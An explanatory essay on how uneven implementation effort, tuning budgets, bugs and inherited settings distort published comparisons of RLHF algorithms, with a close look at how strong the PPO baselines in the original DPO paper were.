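# Unequal implementation effort in comparisons of RLHF algorithms

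## What is compared when one RLHF method is said to beat another?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a stage of training in which a language model learns to produce responses that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Researchers have proposed many algorithms for it, and a paper that introduces a new one usually reports that it beats an older one, such as direct preference optimization (DPO) beating proximal policy optimization (PPO). The report is based on a comparison of a few models trained with each algorithm. Someone wrote the code for each algorithm, chose its settings and ran it, often putting more work into one than the other. How much that matters depends on what the algorithms do and how many choices each leaves to the person running it.

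### The shared objective

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the usual pipeline in three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Next, people look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. These preference pairs train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The training assumes that the chance of a person preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

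$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model. In the last step an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high rewards, and this is the step over which the algorithms compete. They share an objective:

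$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The policy $\pi$ is the language model being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses the policy generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. At $\beta = 0.05$, a response that training has made 22,000 times more likely has half a point subtracted from its reward.

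The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts. Two runs of their smallest model reached KL divergences of around 50 and 85. Both scored higher on the objective, penalty included, than the other runs. But a GPT model acting as judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some of the text ran whole sentences together without spaces. Papers therefore tend to report a win rate as well, which is how often a human or machine judge prefers a model's responses to a fixed set of alternatives.

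### PPO

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is applied to a language model, each round begins with sampling, in which the model writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished response, and the score counts as a reward at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Every token also has its own share of the KL penalty, so the rewards $r_t$ along a response are small adjustments for drift, with one large number at the end.

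A single score for fifty tokens does not show which of them earned it. PPO addresses this with a critic, a second network, typically about as large as the language model, that predicts from each point in the response how much reward is still to come. Write $V(s_t)$ for its prediction when the text so far is $s_t$. The difference between what the critic expected and what it expects one token later is

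$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where the discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 in RLHF. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, add these differences up with shrinking weights. Their method, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the chosen token was than the model's average choice at that point. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much this estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is just $\delta_t$, which has little noise but is wrong wherever the critic is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward actually received minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate is noisy but gives the right gradient on average, however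 bad the critic is. Huang and colleagues used 0.95. In a 53-token summary, the longest they allowed, the final difference then reaches the first token with a weight of about 7%, and the rest of that token's estimate comes from changes in the critic's predictions along the way. The GAE paper also notes that a $\lambda$ below 1 adds bias only when the critic is inaccurate. A good value of $\lambda$ therefore depends on how well the critic was trained.

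The last part of the round is the update. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability when the model sampled it. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had probability 0.10 gets no further push upwards once its probability passes 0.12 if its advantage is positive, and no further push downwards once it falls below 0.08 if its advantage is negative. This limit makes it reasonably safe to take several gradient steps on the same batch. Meanwhile, the critic learns by regression on the observed rewards. The program then discards the batch and samples a new one.

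### DPO

DPO reaches for the same objective without sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin from a known result: for any reward function, the policy that maximises the objective is the reference model reweighted towards high-reward responses,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response, too expensive to compute. But the equation also works backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$, being the same in both, drops out. The probability of a human preference now depends on nothing but the policy and the reference model,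 so one can fit the policy to the preference pairs directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each DPO training step makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the largest updates come from pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO uses no separate reward model or critic, and it generates no text during training. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents PPO and DPO as two ways to optimise one objective. They are related mathematically, but PPO learns from responses that the current model writes, while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. With limited data, the two can produce quite different models.

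### Methods without a critic

A third group keeps the sampling and drops the critic. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that since the reward model scores only complete responses, one may as well treat the whole response as a single action. The old algorithm REINFORCE, from 1992, then applies almost unchanged. It moves the model along

$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

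where $R$ is the reward with the KL penalty already subtracted. Without $b$, a model whose responses all earn between 5 and 6 would push every one of them up, and only the small differences in force would carry information. Subtracting a typical reward, such as the moving average over training so far, removes most of that noise. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the response in question, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one and the pushes from a constant cancel on average.

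REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) finds a better $b$ by sampling $k$ responses to each prompt and comparing each with the rest:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

Confusingly, "baseline" can mean either the quantity $b$ or a rival method in an experiment. Ahmadian and colleagues use the word both ways, for the term that RLOO subtracts and for the methods they test RLOO against. To keep the meanings apart, we call the rival method against which researchers measure a new one a *comparison baseline*, and the quantity subtracted from a reward to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate a *reward baseline*. PPO's critic supplies a learned reward baseline, and many papers use PPO itself as the comparison baseline.

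Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems. Its case against the critic is partly cost, since the critic takes up about as much memory as the policy, and partly difficulty, since a reward that arrives only at the last token is a poor guide for a network that must predict at every token. GRPO samples a group of responses to one question and standardises their rewards:

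$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in a response receives the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward. Lambert shows that removing the division by the standard deviation gives RLOO's advantage up to a constant factor, $(G-1)/G$. The division has a larger effect than this factor. Suppose each of 64 responses earns 1 if correct and 0 if not. A correct response has an advantage of 1.0 under GRPO and 0.51 under RLOO when half are correct, and 7.9 and 1 when it is the only correct one.

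Rewards of 1 and 0 are common in recent work because a program can often check the answer to a mathematics or coding problem. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe this setting, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a deterministic checker replaces the reward model and scores the whole response. It uses no human preferences, so it is not strictly RLHF, but PPO, RLOO and GRPO run as before and the same disputes about which is better carry over. Lambert notes that many such projects also turn off the KL penalty.

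### What each method leaves to the experimenter

Huang and colleagues trained both PPO and DPO on the summarisation task and listed the settings for each. They used one learning rate throughout and did not tune it, so the values below illustrate what an experimenter has to decide but may not be the best choices.

| Setting | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 1 epoch (92,858 pairs) | 1,000,000 sampled responses |
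| Optimiser and learning rate | AdamW, 0.000003 | AdamW, 0.000003 |
| Learning-rate schedule | cosine | linear |
| Batch size | 64 | 512 |
| β (KL penalty) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| γ (discount) | – | 1.0 |
| λ (for GAE) | – | 0.95 |
| Minibatches per batch | – | 1 |
| Passes over each batch | – | 4 |
| ε (policy clipping) | – | 0.2 |
| Clipping range for the critic | – | 0.2 |
| Weight of the critic's loss | – | 0.1 |
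| Clipping of the critic's loss | – | on |
| Sampling temperature | – | 0.7 |

That makes five rows for DPO and fourteen for PPO, and PPO also needs a reward model, whose training had four settings of its own. Trying every combination of three values per setting would take 243 runs for the DPO column and about 4.8 million for the PPO column. Experimenters instead copy values from earlier work and vary only two or three of them, and PPO has many more settings where a copied value might not suit the task. The settings also depend on one another, as $\lambda$ does on the quality of the critic.

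The critic-free methods, such as RLOO and GRPO, fall between PPO and DPO in the number of settings to tune. They drop $\lambda$ and the critic's settings but add the number of responses per prompt, which was 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. Memory use follows a similar order. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models that PPO typically holds in memory at once, namely the policy, the reference model, the critic and the reward model. RLOO and GRPO don't need the critic, and DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. When hardware is limited, a method that uses more memory gets fewer trial runs on the same budget.

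The short list for DPO leaves out its data, which serve much of the purpose that sampling serves in PPO. Someone has to decide which pairs to train on and whether they resemble what the model would write. For one dialogue dataset, Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model to start from, so they trained a reference model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the pairs. They also count DPO's small need for tuning among its merits, with good reason, since it may be the deciding factor for a team with a week and one machine. But needing little tuning is different from producing better responses once both methods have been carefully tuned, and a reader can't tell from a win rate alone which of the two it reflects.

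### Algorithm, implementation and settings

A reported score therefore depends on at least three things. The *algorithm* is the procedure and formulas above. The *implementation* is the code that carries it out, including choices and errors that are not in the formulas. The *settings* are the values the experimenter gives that code.

Before RLHF on language models was common, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of implementation separately from that of the algorithm in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. PPO, whose defining feature is clipping, had a reputation for beating its predecessor TRPO, which limits each update with an explicit constraint instead. They traced most of PPO's gain in reward to "code-level optimizations", which were found only in the code or mentioned as side details, and a smaller part to clipping.

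Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details for RLHF, few of which a reader could have guessed from the equations. One concerns dropout, the random switching-off of parts of a network during training. If it stays on, the same model gives the same token two different probabilities, and PPO's ratio $\rho_t$ departs from 1 before any update. Another concerns the token used to fill empty space. If the same token also marks the end of a text, training ignores the end marker along with the filler, and the model often fails to learn when to stop. Their reward model had learned to score only at the end marker, so a response that broke off earlier had no meaningful score, and their code gave it a fixed −1. They also initialized the critic with the reward model's weights.

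Changing the settings can change which method scores higher, even if the code stays the same. The PPO paper contains an example. Schulman and colleagues tested variants of their objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best result on each task. Clipping scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. An alternative that adjusts a KL penalty during training scored between 0.68 and 0.74 over three settings. Clipping therefore won 0.82 to 0.74 when each method was compared at its best setting. If they had tried clipping only at 0.3 and still tried all three settings of the alternative, the alternative would have won 0.74 to 0.70.

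The line between an algorithm and its settings is not always clear. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update on each batch of samples. At that update, the current policy is still the one that generated the samples, so the probability ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. With this setting, GRPO differs from RLOO in dividing by the standard deviation, in where it applies the KL penalty, and in averaging over response length, along with any other differences between the two implementations.

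## How can uneven effort make an equal or worse method look better?

Researchers who compare two RLHF methods normally keep the task, the starting model and the training data the same for both. Each score then depends on the algorithm, the implementation, the settings and the random seed, a number that determines chance events in training such as the order of the data. Every algorithm has some best average score $S^*$ on the task, which it would reach with complete, correct code and ideal settings. A real experiment falls short of it by some amount $d$, and the seed adds an error $\varepsilon$ in either direction. So the reported gap between methods A and B is

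$$S_A - S_B = (S^*_A - S^*_B) + (d_B - d_A) + (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B)$$

The measured gap between A and B is the difference between the algorithms, $S^*_A - S^*_B$, plus $d_B - d_A$, which is positive when B's code or settings are further from ideal than A's. Readers tend to attribute the whole gap to the algorithms. A then looks better than an equally good B, and it looks better than even a superior B if $d_B - d_A$ is larger than $S^*_B - S^*_A$.

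Nobody can measure $d$ directly, since nobody knows $S^*$. But anyone who improves on an old result with the same algorithm shows that $d$ was at least as large as the improvement. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, did this for matrix factorization, an established method for predicting how people will rate films. They used MovieLens 10M, a standard set of film ratings, and measured prediction error, so lower scores are better. Published results put a Bayesian version of matrix factorization at 0.8197 and the best newer method at 0.7634. Rendle and colleagues set up the old method more carefully and got 0.7633. Its shortfall had therefore been at least 0.0564, slightly more than the newer method's apparent lead of 0.0563. They add that the newer methods might also improve with more tuning, so the old method is not necessarily better, but there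 is no longer any evidence that it is worse.

### The best of 20 settings

One method can outscore an equally good one because it got more attempts, even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose that, across the settings a researcher might plausibly try, the scores of two methods follow the same normal distribution, with mean 50 and standard deviation 2, and for now the seed makes no difference. The researcher tries 20 settings for method A and reports the best score, but runs method B once, at an untuned setting. B scores 50 on average. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so A scores about 53.7 on average, 3.7 points more than B. A also wins 20 times out of 21, because each of the 21 runs is equally likely to be the best.

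A worse method can win in the same way. If A's scores averaged 48 instead of 50, its best of 20 would be 51.7, which is 1.7 points ahead of B. Giving B five trials would raise its best score to 52.3, and giving it 20 would remove the bias. The bias also grows with the effect of the settings on scores. If both methods averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 5, A's false advantage would be 9.3 points, so too little tuning hurts most when a method is sensitive to its settings.

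The example is greatly simplified, since default settings are rarely chosen at random. A default that already scored 52 would cut the gap to 1.7. But something similar happens with real models. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared several types of generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that learns to detect its fakes. They tried 100 random combinations of settings for each type. Most types reached similar scores with enough trials and restarts, and a "bad" type with a large tuning budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. They therefore plotted the best score against the number of trials instead of reporting one number.

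### Why more seeds do not remove the gap

Researchers usually check a doubtful result by repeating the runs with more seeds, which makes $\varepsilon$ smaller but does not change $d$. Suppose the score at any one setting in the example also varies from seed to seed, with a standard deviation of 1. With five seeds per method, the gap of 3.7 has a standard error of about 0.6. With 50 seeds, the standard error is 0.2 but the gap is still 3.7, so the extra runs only make a false result look more certain. Rendle and colleagues point out that statistical significance "measures the variance within one setup". One of the papers they examined reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for Bayesian matrix factorization, but the method's published score was off by more than 0.05.

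More seeds do protect against a different error, mistaking chance variation for a real difference between methods. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. A significance test found a difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), although only the seeds differed. Extra seeds help only if the code uses them. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a model with DPO under three seeds, and it scored exactly 51.18% on a set of school math problems each time because the code had never passed the seed to the component that orders the training data. After Li fixed this, the average was 49.08% with a standard deviation of 0.61.

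Some of the advantage from picking the best of 20 may also be luck, which fresh runs remove. In the example, the scores spread out because some settings really were better. If chance had caused all of the spread, the winning setting would average 50 when rerun. If chance had caused half the variance, it would average about 51.9. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse and study it in prompt search, where researchers often choose a prompt and report its score on the same test questions. Their remedy is to choose the prompt on some questions and score it on others. An RLHF researcher can do the equivalent by retraining at the chosen setting with new seeds and testing on new prompts. If the score holds up, the gain is real, but it comes from tuning that the other method did not get.

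### Four routes to a weak comparison baseline

A baseline can underperform because the researcher tries fewer settings for it, leaves out a component it normally has, keeps defaults that suit another task, or runs code with a bug. All four problems are familiar from other parts of machine learning, some from before RLHF became common.

Too few trials are a problem even when every method gets the same number. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) looked at LoRA, which fine-tunes a language model by training small matrices added to its frozen weights. Of 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA, 46 presented results at a single fixed learning rate. Lee and colleagues then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants separately. In their main example, a small model trained on mathematics, the best scores of all ten methods lay within 0.84 points of each other, but some of the best learning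 rates were ten times as large as others, so a test at any one learning rate would have favoured the methods it suited. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) attributes part of this effect to plain LoRA's very small initial gradients, which make it learn too little at a low learning rate, where a variant with initial gradients about 100 times larger does well. The variants' gains often vanish under a full search.

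The comparison of PPO with TRPO is the clearest case of a missing component. Engstrom and colleagues ran each algorithm with and without PPO's code-level additions, such as rescaled rewards, specially chosen initial weights and a learning rate that falls during training. Most of these additions work with either algorithm. The scores below are average rewards on three simulated robotics tasks.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
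|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

PPO with the additions beats TRPO without them on all three tasks. When TRPO has them too, PPO leads clearly only on Walker2d and loses on Humanoid. This second comparison is still not perfectly even, because Engstrom and colleagues used the standard code's additions for PPO but searched for the best combination for TRPO. That search may account for some of TRPO's lead on Humanoid.

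Settings carried over from another task can be worse than a random guess. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) measured the perplexity of LSTMs, a type of recurrent network from 1997. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better. A small LSTM scored 83.2 on the Wikitext-2 text collection with settings tuned on another collection, the Penn Treebank, and 69.1 with settings tuned on Wikitext-2 itself. Changing the random seed moved scores by only about 0.5, so luck can't explain the improvement. Earlier papers had produced their Wikitext-2 results with the Penn Treebank settings.

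The same thing has happened with optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to a model's weights. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that several papers had compared new optimizers with the standard one, AdamW, using a training recipe inherited from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the recipe's learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. Papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but none was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup was only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

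Bugs are harder to document because a program with a bug often runs normally but scores lower. One warning sign is that two implementations of the same algorithm get different results. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same settings on HalfCheetah, another simulated robotics task, and got average rewards of 1939, 834 and 205. PPO scored 2201. Its lead over the best TRPO implementation was within the noise, but if they had compared it only with the worst, PPO would have scored more than ten times higher. The TRPO implementations also differed in deliberate choices, such as the optimizer for the critic, so bugs may not have caused the gap. Bugs are clearly the cause in other cases, such as one involving DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models.

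A wider search can make up for too few trials or a bad default, but it can't fix missing components or bugs, because every trial runs the same faulty program. Suppose a bug lowers all of B's scores in the earlier example by 4 points. If both methods get 20 trials, A reaches 53.7 and B reaches 49.7, so the comparison is still wrong by 4 points even though the tuning budgets are equal.

### Why the error usually favours the new method

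Uneven effort could hurt either method, but in practice it mostly seems to hurt the older one. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) followed pairs of methods for cleaning up data from a genetics chip. In the papers that introduced them, the new methods beat their older rivals in 18 of 19 comparisons, or 95%. When researchers with no stake in either method later compared the same pairs, the newer one still won more often than not, but only 64% of the time.

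One reason is that researchers tune a method as they develop it. The recurrent highway network, a newer design, had a published perplexity of 65.4 on the Penn Treebank, against 69.0 for an LSTM of similar size. When Melis and colleagues tuned both, the newer network improved by 3.2 points, to 62.2, and the LSTM by 10.7, to 58.3, so the newer network went from 3.6 points ahead to 3.9 behind. Melis and colleagues can't rule out that their setup favoured the LSTM, but they think it more likely that the newer network's inventors had already tuned it heavily, which they regard as nearly unavoidable during development.

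Inventors also know their own method best. Rendle and colleagues list things that an experienced user does without thinking of them as settings, such as shuffling the data, centring it around zero or stopping training early. A newcomer who carefully searches the published settings may never try any of these. Buchka and colleagues suggest that authors look for a bug when their own method gives a bad result but accept a bad result from a rival's method. None of this requires bad faith. A paper with a new method is easier to publish if the method wins, and there is little reward for getting a good score from an old method because, as Rendle and colleagues note, few people regard such a score as worth publishing.

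Weak baseline results then spread to later papers. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) describes researchers who optimised their own method but took the settings for its rivals from an earlier paper, sometimes one that used different data. Other researchers copy the scores themselves. Over five years, many papers used poor matrix factorization results on MovieLens as baselines. Each new paper that beats such a score seems to confirm the previous one, although all of them may depend on one badly configured run.

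Uneven effort is probably not the whole explanation for the drop from 95% to 64%. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, took two pairs of methods from biostatistics and tested each method under the study design that the other method's inventors had used. Three of the four did worse than in their original papers, mainly because the data sets were different. A method can do well in its original paper because its inventors developed it for that kind of data, even if they compared it fairly with other methods.

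### When it favours the old one

An established method has an advantage because its recommended settings reflect many people's work on many tasks, while a new method's settings come from one group. Lucic and colleagues give this as a reason not to run every GAN at its recommended settings, since the wider community had already tuned the popular types.

Allowing each method only one setting for all tasks can have the same effect. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports that on AlgoPerf, a benchmark for optimizers, Muon gained much more from separate tuning on each task than NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW. A comparison that used one setting for all tasks would therefore understate what Muon can do.

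Researchers correcting an earlier comparison can also favor the older method, because they now give it most of their attention. Those who compare many methods at once may not have time to tune any of them. Li compared plain DPO with 19 variants and found none that was significantly better, which Li likens to the GAN result. But the GAN study searched over settings for every type of GAN, whereas Li ran each DPO variant at its published defaults. Li doubts that tuning would change the conclusion, but without the tuning runs, we can't tell whether a variant is no better than plain DPO or its defaults just don't suit the task.

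## How strong was the PPO that DPO was first reported to beat?

The evidence that DPO beats PPO began with three experiments that Rafailov and colleagues published in May 2023. The work they put into PPO varied widely between the experiments. On film reviews, they modified an existing implementation of PPO and tuned it. On Reddit posts, they reported a result for PPO but not its settings or where the model came from. In dialogue, they downloaded a PPO model, could not get good answers out of it, and compared DPO with another method instead.

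| | Film-review sentiment | Reddit summaries | Single-turn dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained with DPO | GPT-2 large | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | Pythia (2.8 billion parameters) |
| Source of the PPO model | their own runs | unknown | a public model with 6 billion parameters |
| PPO settings tried | target KL of 3, 6, 9 and 12, plus tuning without details | unknown | none |
| DPO settings tried | β of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 | β of 0.5 | β of 0.1 |
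| Result | more reward for DPO at every KL | win rate of 61% for DPO, 57% for PPO | PPO no better than a smaller base model |

### Film-review sentiment

In this task, the model reads the first few words of a film review and has to continue it in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, so the true reward was known, which it never is with real human preferences. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 large on film reviews and sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. This gave them six pairs per opening, or 150,000 in all, and they labelled the higher-scoring continuation in each pair as preferred. DPO learned from these pairs, as did PPO's reward model. A variant called PPO-GT (for "ground truth") used the classifier's score as its reward instead.

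The design was fair to PPO in two ways. First, it accounted for how far each method drifted from the reference model, which affects reward. Rafailov and colleagues varied the setting that limits drift in each method, measured reward and KL divergence every 100 training steps, and plotted one against the other. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL value. Second, they included PPO-GT, a version of PPO trained on the ground-truth reward instead of a learned reward model. DPO beat it too, so a poor reward model can't be the whole reason PPO did worse.

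DPO's lead over PPO-GT also shows that PPO-GT stopped short of the optimum, because no method could beat a PPO run that had fully optimised the shared objective with the true reward. We can't tell from the plot whether PPO always stops short on this task (a lower $S^*$) or whether better settings would have closed the gap (a larger $d$).

Rafailov and colleagues normalised PPO's rewards, used large batches of 1,024 samples and tuned it further, and they plotted an off-the-shelf version of PPO-GT next to their own. But they do not say which settings they tuned or how many values they tried. The final sweep tried four target KLs for PPO. Changing the target KL mostly moves PPO along its curve, while changing settings such as the learning rate, λ or the critic's training could raise the whole curve. The DPO sweep was just as narrow, since it varied only β, but DPO has far fewer other settings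 to get wrong. The sweep had 22 runs across all the methods, including two simpler ones, so most settings probably had a single run.

It is also unclear what "off-the-shelf" meant. The main text cites trlX, an open-source RLHF library, but the appendix attributes the settings to TRL, a different library.

The data suited DPO unusually well because the pairs came from the model that DPO started from, and the classifier labelled them without the disagreements and mistakes of human raters. Neither was true of the other two tasks.

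### Reddit summaries

For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues started from a GPT-J model that CarperAI, the group behind trlX, had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each method's summaries against human-written ones. They repeated the comparison at sampling temperatures from 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, to 1, where it samples from its full distribution.

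Both methods did best at temperature 0, where DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. PPO was much more sensitive to temperature, and at high temperatures it did no better than the original GPT-J model. Reporting each method at its best temperature helped PPO, because DPO's lead would have been much larger at temperature 1.

Rafailov and colleagues also asked volunteers, mostly Stanford students, to compare the two models directly. The volunteers preferred DPO's summaries (at temperature 0.25) to PPO's (at temperature 0) in 58% of 272 judgments. Most pairs had two judges, so the standard error is between 3 and 4 points, and DPO's lead is probably not due to chance. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when also told that a summary should leave out irrelevant details. Rafailov and colleagues used the longer prompt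 for their main results because it generally matched the human win rates better.

They then tested both models on news articles, without further training. At temperature 0, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries, and PPO won 26%. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. This makes it less likely that DPO's lead was peculiar to Reddit posts. But both tests used the same PPO model, so any weakness in its training would affect both results.

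Rafailov and colleagues do not say whether they trained that PPO model themselves or used the one CarperAI had put online for this task by January 2023. CarperAI explained how it trained its model in a Weights & Biases tutorial, *Implementing RLHF*, and reported that PPO had lowered the model's ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with human-written summaries. The tutorial rightly warns that ROUGE does not capture human preference, but it gives no win rate that would show how good the PPO model was.

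There is some evidence that PPO could do better on this task. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, trained Pythia models on the same Reddit data. Human raters preferred the PPO model with about 6 billion parameters to the SFT model it started from more than 70% of the time. The PPO model of Rafailov and colleagues beat its SFT model in only 57% of 122 human judgments. The models, raters and sampling settings differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the PPO model in the DPO paper was not especially strong.

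DPO may also have had room to improve. Rafailov and colleagues say that they did not meaningfully tune β for this task and that the results may therefore understate DPO. They did use a β of 0.5 instead of their usual 0.1. Because PPO's settings are unknown and DPO was barely tuned, the four-point gap is weak evidence about which algorithm is better when both are well tuned.

### Dialogue

The dialogue task used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses and a label for the one a person preferred. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses and then applied DPO with their default settings. For PPO, they downloaded a model instead of training their own. It was *ppo_hh_pythia-6B* (2023), which reciprocate had uploaded four months before the DPO paper came out.

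They found no prompt or temperature at which this model beat the base Pythia-2.8B, which was less than half its size and had no preference training. That points to a problem with this model or with how they prompted it, because PPO can work on this kind of data. Havrilla and colleagues trained PPO models of four sizes, from 160 million to 20 billion parameters, on the helpfulness part of the dataset, and human raters preferred each to an SFT model of the same size at least 60% of the time. They found that PPO needed large batches and had to stop before it overfitted to the reward model. It is not clear whether the downloaded model was trained with the same recipe.

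Rafailov and colleagues had no usable PPO model for their dialogue experiment, so they substituted "best of 128". For each prompt, the SFT model writes 128 responses, and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. They called this a rough proxy for PPO, citing their Reddit results and the fact that both methods aim to maximize the same reward. DPO matched or beat it while using a small fraction of the compute to generate each answer. Best of 128 is a strong method, and many PPO models might lose to it. But it involves no reinforcement learning, so we can't infer from its score how well a properly trained PPO model would have done. The experiment is good evidence that DPO works, but it adds almost nothing to the comparison with PPO.

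### Why DPO spread

DPO would have been appealing even if it had only matched PPO, because it was so much easier to run. Havrilla and colleagues report that PPO can spend up to ten times as long generating responses, a step DPO skips, as on the forward and backward passes that update the model. In *RLHF progress*, a November 2023 post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert noted that adding DPO to a standard training program took four to six lines of code for the loss. Most academic groups already had such a program, and few had a working PPO setup.

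Even so, DPO took several months to catch on. In *Lecture 6* of his later course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF at all, and that finding the right data and settings for DPO took until about autumn. The breakthrough came with two sets of open chat models. Hugging Face built Zephyr-β on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 2, whose largest version had 70 billion parameters. Both used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4, and a learning rate of 0.0000005, half the default in the DPO paper.

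The Allen Institute copied its settings from the Zephyr team, which had searched for them in a closely related project. The institute's first 70-billion-parameter run succeeded, which Lambert, who worked on it, described as a first in his career. A method can seem to need no tuning when someone else has already tuned it. A group trying PPO on the same data would have had to work out much of its own recipe.

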